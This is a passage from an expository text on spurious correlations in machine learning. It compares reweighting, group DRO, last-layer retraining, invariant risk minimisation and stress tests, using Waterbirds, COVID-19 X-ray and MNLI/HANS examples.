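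Discarding data removes conditions altogether. If the developer keeps a random 100 of the 900 majority patients, any particular borderline patient has an 8 in 9 chance of being left out. If the closest remaining patients also have x = 2 and x = −2, the max-margin classifier becomes a = 0.5 and b = 0. Discarding data also changes how much a model has to memorise. With 50 patients in each of the four groups of the original example, a model that follows the tag still has to memorise 100 patients, but one that follows exposure has to memorise only about 40.

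This approach, called subsampling, worked well on both image datasets. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the training images, and a large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best reweighted model had a worst-group error of 25.6%, although its average error was almost the same (11.3%, against 11.1% for the subsampled network). With subsampling, making the network larger lowered both average and worst-group error. But ordinary ERM on all the images had an average error of only 4.6%, so a developer choosing by average held-out error would have rejected the subsampled network.

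Reweighting can also help a large model if the developer limits how closely it fits the training data. Sagawa and colleagues did this by adding a strong penalty on large parameter values. Worst-group error fell and average error rose, although on CelebA a small model still had the lowest worst-group error.

Group-robust training goes further than equal weights. Its best-known form, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks for the model f that minimises the highest loss of any group g:

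max over g of R̂_g(f)

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss, such as waterbirds on land. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applied it to neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues describe it as usually more effective than reweighting, but it has the same difficulty with networks that can fit every training example. Once every group's loss is close to zero, training has almost nothing left to correct. They report that group DRO improved strongly regularised networks but did not help standard networks that reached zero training error.

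### Retraining only the last layer

The methods so far retrain the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether that was necessary, since a network may have learned the causal feature but given it too little weight. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey.

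| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% of images | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background could recognise the birds once the background was removed. A network's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers, so the fault seemed to lie in those weights. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the earlier layers and retrained the last one on a small held-out set with equal numbers of images from each group. This retraining is a logistic regression and takes little computing time, yet the retrained network's worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded that of the best existing methods. Retraining the last layer on images the network had already seen worked less well.

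They also tested images like those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks had used only the digit and ignored the car or truck below it. When the digit matched the vehicle in only 95% or 99% of the training images, retraining the last layer let the network tell cars from trucks almost as well as one trained without the digits. When the digit matched in every image, retraining worked for easier pictures, such as coats and dresses, but not so well for cars and trucks. So a few counterexamples may be enough for a network to learn the causal feature, even if they are too few to make the network rely on it.

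The method cannot recover information lost in earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all the layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. The Waterbirds networks had also been pretrained on the large ImageNet collection, which may be why their features were so good.

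Some researchers found that retraining a network's last layer on held-out data helped even when that data was as unbalanced as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two image and two text benchmarks. The team first suspected that retraining helped because networks represent seen and unseen images differently, but their measurements did not support this. Retraining gave no improvement over standard training (ERM) when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out set was better balanced.

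Hill and colleagues conclude that two methods which seem not to need balanced groups are balancing them indirectly. One balances the classes, which in some data sets also makes the groups more equal. The other, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

exp(−γ p̂)

where p̂ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, and γ is a setting. A further factor adjusts for class size. With γ = 4, an example that the network gave a 10% chance of its correct label counts about 25 times as much as an example in the same class that it gave 90%. Examples with a misleading correlate tend to be the ones the network got wrong, so they gain weight without anybody having to label them.

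### Generated images and other recent results

Subsampling discards real images, and reweighting repeats the same few. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) instead generate new images for the rare groups, without knowing which groups exist. They cluster the training images within each class using features from a pretrained network, then train an image generator to produce images of a chosen cluster. The generator makes as many new images as there are real ones, mostly for small clusters. It also makes a balanced set for retraining the classifier's last layer.

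The table gives worst-group accuracy from their comparison, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets where reported. A dash means the comparison has no figure. MetaShift is another image benchmark.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 89.9% (0.6) | 88.9% (1.3) | – |
| Last-layer retraining | validation | 92.9% (0.2) | 88.3% (1.1) | 72.8% (0.6) |
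| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 64.6% (2.3) |
| Just Train Twice | none | – | 40.6% | – |
| SAGE | none | 89.5% (0.1) | 85.7% (0.3) | 79.1% (1.8) |

Ordinary ERM scored 73.2% on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CelebA, so SAGE nearly doubled the CelebA figure. But SAGE's average accuracy on CelebA was 90.1%, compared with 95.5% for ERM, so choosing by the usual held-out score would again have meant picking the correlational model.

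The two rows for Just Train Twice show how much its results depend on model selection. The method trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first misclassified. It needs no group labels in training, but its developers used them in validation to choose the settings. Without group labels in validation, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was about half as high, and lower than ordinary ERM's.

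In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that selection can also fail because a network with low worst-group accuracy may still contain the best features, and so do best once it has a new last layer. ProME therefore saves several versions of a network during training, fits a new last layer to each one on group-balanced validation data, and only then compares them. Its average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. ProME uses labelled validation data both to fit the last layers and to choose among them. Its main comparison takes the other methods' scores from their original publications, so some of the gain could come from differences in how each team ran its experiments.

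A developer who is collecting new data may not need equal numbers from every group. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy, averaged over four groups, of an ideal linear classifier trained on each of 117,649 mixtures of those groups. Perfect balance gave 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixtures reached at least 91.8%, including some that were far from balanced. These figures assume two equally clear features with normally distributed noise. In experiments on real images and text, several mixtures also did about as well as a balanced one.

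Small differences between methods are unreliable. Over three runs, ordinary ERM on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so two runs of the same method could easily differ by 5 or 6 points. A single run that beats ERM by that much is weak evidence that a method is better, and even three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. SAGE led the next-best method without group labels by 7.7 points on CelebA but only 0.8 on Waterbirds, which Hill and colleagues note contains some wrong labels.

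The method that does best on one dataset may not do best on another. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, last-layer retraining did best on Waterbirds, group DRO on CelebA and SAGE on MetaShift, where last-layer retraining scored about 6 points lower.

Methods without group labels also have to infer the groups, usually from a network's errors or from clusters of similar images. Luo and colleagues say some of their small clusters may reflect a pose or the lighting instead of the correlate. Delzer and Bender had the same problem when their clusters matched the background colour instead of gender. Generating more images of an unusual pose does no obvious harm, but it does not help the network stop using gender.

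### When balancing the right groups still fails

Even with correct group labels, balancing can leave the correlate useful. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study what balancing does under different causal graphs. They write Z for the correlate and give each example a weight of

P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

which makes the label and the correlate independent. In the first hospital, this is 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, for an ill patient with a tag, and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for an ill patient without one.

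The best model for the balanced data provably relies only on the causal features if two conditions hold in the original data. Among examples with the same label, the causal features must be unrelated to the correlate. Among examples with the same value of the correlate, the rest of the input must be unrelated to the label and the causal features. The running example meets both conditions because illness is the staff's only reason for tagging a patient.

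Suppose instead that exposure and a crowded ward are separate causes of illness, each affecting half of the patients. The staff tag everyone from a crowded ward, but nobody records the crowding. The chance of illness is 90% with both causes, 50% with one and 10% with neither. At first, half of both the tagged and the untagged patients are exposed, so exposure is unrelated to the tag. After the developer balances the tag against illness, 40% of the tagged patients and 60% of the untagged patients are exposed, so the balancing has created a correlation between exposure and the tag. The tag also still helps to predict illness, because 79% of exposed patients with a tag are now ill, compared with 70% of exposed patients without one.

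Schrouff and colleagues tested several graphs with images of handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as small or large, and the correlate was a strip of red or blue noise at the top of the image. They measured accuracy on data in which the correlate was not associated with the label.

| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strip colour correlated with label | 71.7% | 38.0% |
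| Same, balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| A second correlate added, only the first balanced | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Strip colour depends on both label and Z, balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well in the simplest case. In the third row, the images also contained a green cross whose position was associated with the label, and balancing the strip's colour did not remove that association. In the last row, one colour appeared only when both the label and Z were 0, so balancing the label against Z could not remove the association between colour and label.

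Other remedies can also interfere with balancing. In another experiment, models predicted from the text of an Amazon review whether readers had found it helpful. The researchers added a correlate by attaching one of two meaningless endings to common words. When they trained models on the original data, a penalty on predictions that varied with the correlate made accuracy stable across environments. On balanced data, the same penalty at moderate strength made accuracy less stable, and the models were less accurate overall. As in the crowded ward, balancing had linked the causal features to the correlate, so the penalty also suppressed some of the causal information.

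The right remedy therefore depends on a causal graph that developers rarely have. For CelebA, Schrouff and colleagues tried to infer the problem from the effects of different remedies. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, and pretraining on ImageNet raised it to 72.6%, still well below the average accuracy of 87.4%. Training on the original data with the penalty lowered it to 14.6%. They took this pattern as a sign of a correlate besides gender, but found no strong candidate among the photographs' recorded attributes.

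## Testing on data from other environments

Balancing the groups works only if a developer already knows which feature is the correlate. Data from a second environment can help identify it. In the running example, the tag rule's accuracy falls from 90% in the first hospital to 10% in the second, while the exposure rule's stays at 80%. A developer with labelled records from both hospitals could see this without knowing what the tag was for.

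It matters how the developer combines the scores. Suppose eight hospitals use the tag as the first hospital does and one uses it as the second does. The tag rule's average accuracy is then 81%, so it still beats the exposure rule. Its worst accuracy is 10%, so a developer who compares models by their worst hospital would reject it. Arjovsky and colleagues use the stricter standard and define the risk to minimise as

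R_OOD(f) = max over e of Rᵉ(f)

Here e ranges over every environment that could arise, including unobserved ones, so nobody can compute this maximum. The highest risk among the available environments may be lower.

### Detecting COVID-19 from the wrong parts of an X-ray

In 2020, many research teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested whether such networks would work in other hospitals (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). They trained a widely used type of network on each of two datasets. They built Dataset I the way earlier teams had, taking the COVID-19 cases from one source and nearly all the other patients from another. For Dataset II, they chose two collections from the same region of Spain, which they expected to differ less. The AUCs are averages over repeated training runs.

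| | Dataset I | Dataset II |
|---|---|---|
| Images without COVID-19 | 112,120 from one American hospital | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia |
| Images with COVID-19 | 312, from scientific papers and websites | 1,596 from several hospitals in the Valencia region |
| AUC on held-out images from the same dataset | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| AUC on the other dataset | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The network trained on Dataset I lost about half of its advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) when tested on the Spanish images. The network trained on Dataset II did no better when tested on Dataset I, although Dataset II's images came from a single region. In both datasets, anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the diagnosis.

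DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did not narrow the gap. The two datasets might also have used different standards for a COVID-19 case. X-rays in scientific papers probably show clear signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal lungs. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. A network trained with these labels had an AUC of 0.973 on held-out images and 0.74 on Dataset I, so most of the gap remained.

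They then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, to look for the features responsible. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the image edges, the shoulders and the laterality markers, which are letters that label the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

To test whether the markers affected the prediction, the researchers swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. In the image without COVID-19, the predicted probability of the disease rose from about one in a million to about 50%. In the other image it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network must also have used other features there. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which rarely changed either prediction as much. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of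 an image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the predicted probability, from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120.

Both datasets would have been safer if each hospital had supplied data from patients with and without the disease, as DeGrave and Janizek recommend in an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Janizek adds that the choice of network had a limited effect on performance, while better data had a large one.

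Even when every hospital supplies patients with and without the disease, the proportions may differ. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech et al., 2018) trained a network on pooled X-rays from two American hospital systems. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from both systems together, but only 0.805 on the images from one and 0.733 on those from the other. At a third system, in Indiana, it was 0.815. Pneumonia was much more common in one of the two training systems, so a rule that ranked patients only by hospital system had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. Scoring each system separately revealed that pooling had made the hospital system itself a useful correlate of pneumonia.

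Some networks keep their accuracy on data from other environments. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the same source as the training data, and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three external datasets. At the chosen threshold, the network detected only about half of the COVID-19 cases. A developer comparing internal AUCs would probably have preferred a network that scored 0.99, although scores from different datasets are not strictly comparable.

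Some data collections also contain fewer obvious correlates than others. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that respond to a single property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate a dataset's COVID-19 patients from the rest, the property is a correlate in that dataset. Sharpness and contrast were both correlates in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither was a correlate in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method can only find correlates that somebody has thought to test for.

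### Looking for a relationship that stays the same

Scores from other environments reveal that a model relies on a non-causal correlate only if the correlate predicts the label poorly enough in some environment to change the ranking of the models. In the two training environments of Coloured MNIST, colour agrees with the label for 80% and 90% of images, and the digit agrees for 75% in both. In both environments, therefore, a rule that uses colour scores higher than one that uses the digit. But only colour's agreement with the label changes between the environments, and a few hundred images from each would be enough to detect the change.

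This suggests a different criterion, called invariance. Let Φ(X) be whatever a model extracts from the input, which could be one recorded feature or the output of a neural network. It is invariant if

E[Y | Φ(X) = h]

is the same in every environment, for each value h that occurs in all of them. For a 0/1 label, this means that the same extracted value always implies the same probability of Y = 1.

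Invariance alone is not enough to select a model. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a predictor that uses no features can be invariant but nearly useless. A developer therefore has to look for the most accurate of the invariant predictors.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) turned invariance into a statistical procedure in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*. It has four steps:

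1. List every subset of the recorded features, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether the label depends on those features in the same way in every environment. In a linear model, this means the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
3. Keep the subsets that pass.
4. Report the features that belong to every subset that passed.

The procedure assumes that the records include the label's direct causes and that the label responds to them in the same way in every environment. The set of direct causes should then pass the test, and if it does, any feature that belongs to every passing subset must be a direct cause. If the test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that the procedure reports only direct causes.

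The procedure returns no features for the two hospitals in the running example. Half of the patients are ill in both hospitals, so the empty subset passes, and no feature belongs to it. Suppose instead that 70% of patients in the second hospital have been exposed, compared with 50% in the first. The table shows the chance of illness for one value of each subset.

| Features in the subset | Patients compared | First hospital | Second hospital | Passes |
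|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 50% | 62% | no |
| Exposure | exposed | 80% | 80% | yes |
| Tag | tagged | 90% | 15% | no |
| Both | exposed and tagged | 97% | 31% | no |

The procedure now reports exposure, but it needed a second difference between the hospitals. Without that difference, it reported no feature rather than a wrong one.

The method is hard to apply to images, where the recorded features are pixels and no single pixel is a meaningful cause. It also becomes slow as the number of features grows. The 46 variables in the pneumonia records, for example, form about 70 trillion subsets. Arjovsky and colleagues mention both problems and designed their own method to avoid them.

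### Invariant risk minimisation

In invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a network learns what to extract from the input, so nobody has to list the candidate features. Arjovsky and colleagues introduce it with three variables:

- X₁ := noise with variance σ²
- Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ is the cause of the label and X₂ is an effect of it. In one training environment σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20. A linear regression then gives these coefficients:

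| Features used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficient in both environments. It is also the least accurate, with an average squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, compared with less than 1 for the regression on both features. ERM on the pooled data gives X₂ a weight of about 0.94. If somebody then sets X₂ to a million, the prediction will be wrong by almost a million.

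Two other methods also fail on this example. Invariant causal prediction rejects even X₁, because the errors have different variances in the two environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, minimising the highest risk among the training environments amounts to training on a weighted mixture of them, and a model trained on any such mixture here still favours X₂.

IRM splits the model into a representation Φ and a classifier w that turns the representation into a prediction. It solves the problem

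minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w

on the condition that, in each training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ would have a lower risk than w. If Φ includes colour, the best classifier in Coloured MNIST differs between the environments, so no single w meets the condition. If Φ includes only the digit, one classifier is best in both.

Checking this condition exactly would require finding the best classifier for each environment every time Φ changed. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1, in which Φ gives the prediction directly and w is a single number that multiplies it:

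minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The slope is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the risk in that environment. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the best multiplier for the rule Y = X₁ is exactly 1 in both environments. The ERM rule incurs a penalty because its best multiplier is 0.985 in one environment and 1.008 in the other. The setting λ determines how much weight the penalty gets relative to accuracy.

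The table gives accuracy on Coloured MNIST. The first two rows are calculated for perfect rules, and the others are Arjovsky and colleagues' results with neural networks.

| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that uses only colour | 85% | 10% |
| Rule that uses only the digit | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

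IRM scored about 50 points higher than ERM in the test environment and about 17 points lower in training. It came within about 6 points of a network given images without colour, although its training did not identify colour as the correlate.

### How IRM can fail

Coloured MNIST has one correlate and two training environments. With more correlates, some combination of them may be invariant in the training environments by accident. Suppose two readings on a hospital form, S₁ and S₂, are effects of illness. For ill patients they average 3 and 1 in one hospital, and 1 and 3 in another. For well patients the averages are the same with a minus sign, and the noise is the same everywhere. The sum S₁ + S₂ then averages 4 for ill patients in both hospitals and passes any test of invariance, but it could have any average in a third hospital.

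Adding a third hospital to the training data would usually expose this combination. But Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski prove in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a linear setting, IRM can fail in this way unless there are more training environments than dimensions of correlates. An image may have thousands of these dimensions, and few datasets have that many environments. For nonlinear models, they show that a predictor can almost satisfy the IRM condition in training and still behave like an ERM model on data that differ enough from the training environments.

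IRMv1 is also limited because it only checks the effect of multiplying every prediction by the same number. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRMv1 can accept a predictor that is not invariant, even on very simple problems with unlimited data. A variant of the running example shows how.

Suppose exposure predicts illness correctly for 90% of patients. The tag agrees with illness for 80% of patients in one training hospital, 70% in another, and only 10% in the new hospital. We code illness as 1 and health as −1, and use squared loss. By symmetry, two numbers describe each model: the size of its prediction when exposure and the tag agree, and the size when they disagree. All three models below predict in the direction of exposure.

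| Model | Exposure and tag agree | They disagree | Average training loss | Loss in the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| ERM | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The IRMv1 model uses the tag, since its predictions are much less confident when the tag disagrees with exposure. Yet no common multiplier would reduce its loss in either training hospital, so its penalty is zero. Its training loss is also lower than the exposure-only model's, so no value of λ would make IRMv1 select the exposure-only model. The IRMv1 model does worse than ERM in the new hospital. Kamath and colleagues found that this can happen with IRMv1 more generally.

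The three models would make the same yes-or-no predictions here, so only the estimated probabilities are worse. The extra solution also disappears when exposure gives the correct prediction for less than about 85% of patients. In Coloured MNIST, the digit gives the correct prediction for only 75% of images, which may be one reason IRM did well there.

### Choosing a model when the target is unknown

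IRM has settings such as λ, and a developer must choose them by some score. The usual held-out score would undo the method's work, because on Coloured MNIST it favours ERM by about 17 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, studied this problem in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They compared three ways of choosing a model:

- Training-environment validation uses held-out examples from the environments that supplied the training data.
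- Leave-one-environment-out validation trains on all but one of those environments, scores the model on the remaining one, and repeats this for each.
- Test-environment validation uses labelled examples from the target environment itself.

Coloured MNIST shows how much this choice matters. The table gives the scores a developer would use to compare a perfect colour rule with a perfect digit rule.

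| Selection method | Colour rule | Digit rule | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 85% | 75% | colour |
| Leave one environment out | 85% | 75% | colour |
| Test-environment validation | 10% | 75% | digit |

Holding out each training environment in turn for validation does not help here, because colour predicts the label well in both. Validating on the target environment does help, but it requires labelled data from that environment, where the model is supposed to work without any.

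Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets with several environments each, and tried the same number of settings for every method. When they chose settings by training-environment validation, carefully tuned ERM averaged about 67% accuracy in new environments, and no other method beat it by more than about a point. Choosing settings by leaving out one training environment at a time gave lower scores on average, perhaps because each model then had less training data.

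DomainBed's version of Coloured MNIST holds out each of the three environments in turn, so its scores average over easy and hard targets. ERM and IRM both scored about 52% with training-environment validation. With test-environment validation, IRM scored about 68% and ERM about 58%. So IRM had a clear advantage only when the developer could see results from the target environment.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method for generalizing to new environments is incomplete without a rule for selecting its settings. Their results are not strong evidence against invariance itself, because the environments in most of the datasets differ in style or camera location and were not designed to reverse a correlate's relationship with the label.

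Later comparisons have not established any method as the best. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) still describe ERM as often the most accurate method in new environments on popular benchmarks, and argue that many of these benchmarks are poor tests of reliance on correlates. The ProME experiments showed that selection was still a problem in 2026.

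### Using the same external data again

A developer who repeatedly uses an external test set to choose models turns it into another validation set. The chosen model will then suit that environment, including its correlates. In the running example's second hospital, illness is much more common among patients without a tag. A rule that predicts illness for every untagged patient scores 90% there, so it would beat the exposure rule. A developer who selected models by their scores there would again choose a correlational model, which would score 10% in the first hospital.

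Testing the model on more patients from the second hospital would make the score for that hospital more precise, but it would not prevent this, because one hospital's score is little evidence of how performance varies between hospitals. The sample size for estimating that variation is the number of hospitals, which is often three or four.

In the COVID-19 experiments, the external dataset was a fair test because DeGrave and colleagues used only images from the training dataset to choose which version of each network to keep. If they had tried hundreds of versions and kept the one with the best external AUC, they would have needed a third dataset to find out how well it worked elsewhere. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise limited how often a method could use data from the target environment, and recommended that researchers state clearly when they use such data to select a model.

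### Correlates that hold in every available hospital

Some correlates may not change between the environments that a developer can test. DeGrave and colleagues found signs of this in their data. Patient positioning differed between the COVID-19 and non-COVID-19 images in a similar way in both datasets. Networks could also predict a patient's sex in images from the other dataset, with an AUC of at least 0.94. If more men than women in both places had COVID-19, sex would improve a network's external score as well as its internal one. The researchers therefore warned that part of the remaining AUC of 0.76 might come from correlates, and concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. They did not measure how much positioning or sex contributed, so the size of that minority is uncertain.

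Oh and Jin (2026) give a general argument for this warning in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, with patient positioning as a possible example. Suppose one model detects COVID-19 from the lungs and another from the patient's position, and both features match the diagnosis equally well in every hospital anyone can test. The models then make identical predictions on all the available data, so their validation results are identical in every hospital.

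If position and disease are not correlated at an additional hospital, the model that uses position fails there, and the developer can distinguish it from the other model. If they are still correlated, the two models still have the same score. Testing at more hospitals therefore rules out only the correlates that fail in at least one of them. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) also names positioning as a common correlate and notes that additional data do not necessarily help.

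The conclusion follows from the assumption that the two features always agree, so how much it matters in practice depends on how often real correlates come close to that. DeGrave and colleagues saw the positioning difference in only two datasets, which is weak evidence that it would hold everywhere. If a correlate agreed with the disease slightly less often than the lungs do, the models would differ on some patients. But if they differed on only one patient in a thousand, a developer would need a very large test set to see the difference in the scores.

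Data from more environments can strengthen the case for the wrong model when a stable correlate predicts the label better than the recorded causes do. If every available hospital used red tags as the first one does, the tag rule would beat the exposure rule by 10 points in all of them. Testing for invariance would not help either, because the probability of illness given a tag would be the same in every hospital as long as the hospitals had similar shares of ill patients.

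DeGrave and colleagues recommend explaining what a network relies on before hospitals use it. Oh and Jin accept that such explanations can be accurate, but point out that a saliency map highlights a laterality marker the same way it highlights a shadow on the lung. The researchers could recognise the marker as a correlate because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for. Building a model to use only certain features requires the same kind of knowledge, since somebody has to decide which features to allow.

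Oh and Jin note that a single patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy patient could show which feature a model uses, because the two models would give different diagnoses. By assumption, no hospital has such a patient in its records. A developer could look for a ward that positions ill and healthy patients identically, or could edit an X-ray to add signs of disease without changing the patient's position. Either approach requires knowing beforehand what counts as disease and what counts as positioning.

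## Stress tests that change one feature on purpose

A tester who edits an X-ray creates the patient that no hospital has in its records. Such an edit is a form of stress test. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- A stratified test divides the test set by some feature and scores each part separately.
- A shifted test scores the model on data from another distribution, which the tester either collects elsewhere or makes by altering the inputs.
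- A contrastive test changes individual inputs and compares the model's output before and after each change.

Each kind of test checks a stated expectation, for example that switching the tag will not change the prediction. The table shows these tests applied to the two rules from the first hospital.

| Test | Tag rule | Exposure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified: tagged and untagged patients | 90% and 90% right | 80% and 80% right |
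| Stratified: tag matches illness or does not | 100% and 0% right | 80% and 80% right |
| Shifted: the second hospital | 10% right | 80% right |
| Contrastive: switch the tag in each record | every prediction changes | no prediction changes |

Dividing the patients by tag alone does not reveal the failure, because the tag is wrong equally often in both groups. The tester has to divide them by both tag and illness. The shifted test exposes the failure, but if the hospitals also differed in other ways, the tester could not tell which difference lowered the accuracy.

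The contrastive test changes only the tag. It needs no labels, and it works even when the records contain no minority patients. Recall the version of the example in which exposure, illness and the tag always coincide, so that four rules score 100% on any held-out set. Two edited records are enough to tell all four apart:

| The rule predicts illness for patients who are | Exposed patient, tag removed | Unexposed patient, tag added |
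|---|---|---|
| exposed | ill | well |
| tagged | well | ill |
| both exposed and tagged | well | well |
| exposed or tagged, or both | ill | ill |

Edits also measure how much a model relies on each feature. In the original example, the best model that uses both features gives an exposed, tagged patient a 97% chance of illness. Removing the tag from the record lowers this to 31%, while removing the exposure lowers it only to 69%.

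### Editing the record does not change the patient

A contrastive test intervenes on the model's input, not on the world. Let Ŷ be the model's prediction. Setting the tag in a record to 1 measures P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 1)), which is 1 for the tag rule. The causal question is about the chance of illness after somebody hangs a tag on the bed, P(Y = 1 | do(S = 1)), which is 0.5.

Now let S be the contaminated blanket, which causes illness. The rule that follows S is the same function as before, so P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 1)) is still 1. But giving a patient the blanket now leads to illness 90% of the time. The test shows that the rule relies on S in both cases, but judging whether that is a mistake requires knowing how S relates to illness. The same applies to the laterality markers that DeGrave and colleagues swapped.

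### Sentences with the same words

Language is convenient for stress tests because people can easily write two sentences that differ in only one respect. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it or does neither. MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, has about 393,000 training pairs.

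McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks trained on MNLI used three shortcuts. The broadest, lexical overlap, is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The subsequence shortcut also requires them to appear consecutively, and the constituent shortcut requires them to form a complete grammatical unit. In the MNLI training set, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 contradict it, so it is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to, about as often as the red tag. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a network could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut.

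The researchers generated a test set called HANS, with 30,000 pairs from 30 templates. The shortcuts give the wrong answer for half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer saw the doctor". The table shows accuracy on the pairs where each shortcut fails. Guessing would score 50%.

| Network | MNLI test set | Lexical overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
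|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA, which ignores word order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM, which reads words in order | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN, which uses a grammatical analysis | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT, pretrained on a large body of text | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four networks were at least 93% accurate on examples where the shortcuts give the right answer. Difficulty alone does not explain the gap between these examples and the ones where the shortcuts fail. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI and scored 76% on it, but they were about equally accurate when the answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

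### Teaching a network to pass

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% for all three shortcuts, whether the shortcut gave the right answer or the wrong one, while its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. One could therefore object that a model can learn to pass a known test without otherwise changing.

To check, the researchers repeated the training five times, leaving out six of the 30 sentence types each time, and tested the network on the missing types. The table shows some of BERT's results.

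| Missing type | Right answer | Trained on MNLI only | With the other types added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The tourists said that" something happened, so it happened | no | 22% | 98% |
| "Probably" something happened, so it happened | no | 8% | 84% |
| "Unless the senators ran", so they ran | no | 50% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran", so he ran | yes | 100% | 3% |
| A was helped by B, so A helped B | no | 0% | 0% |
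| A was helped by B, so B helped A | yes | 100% | 0% |

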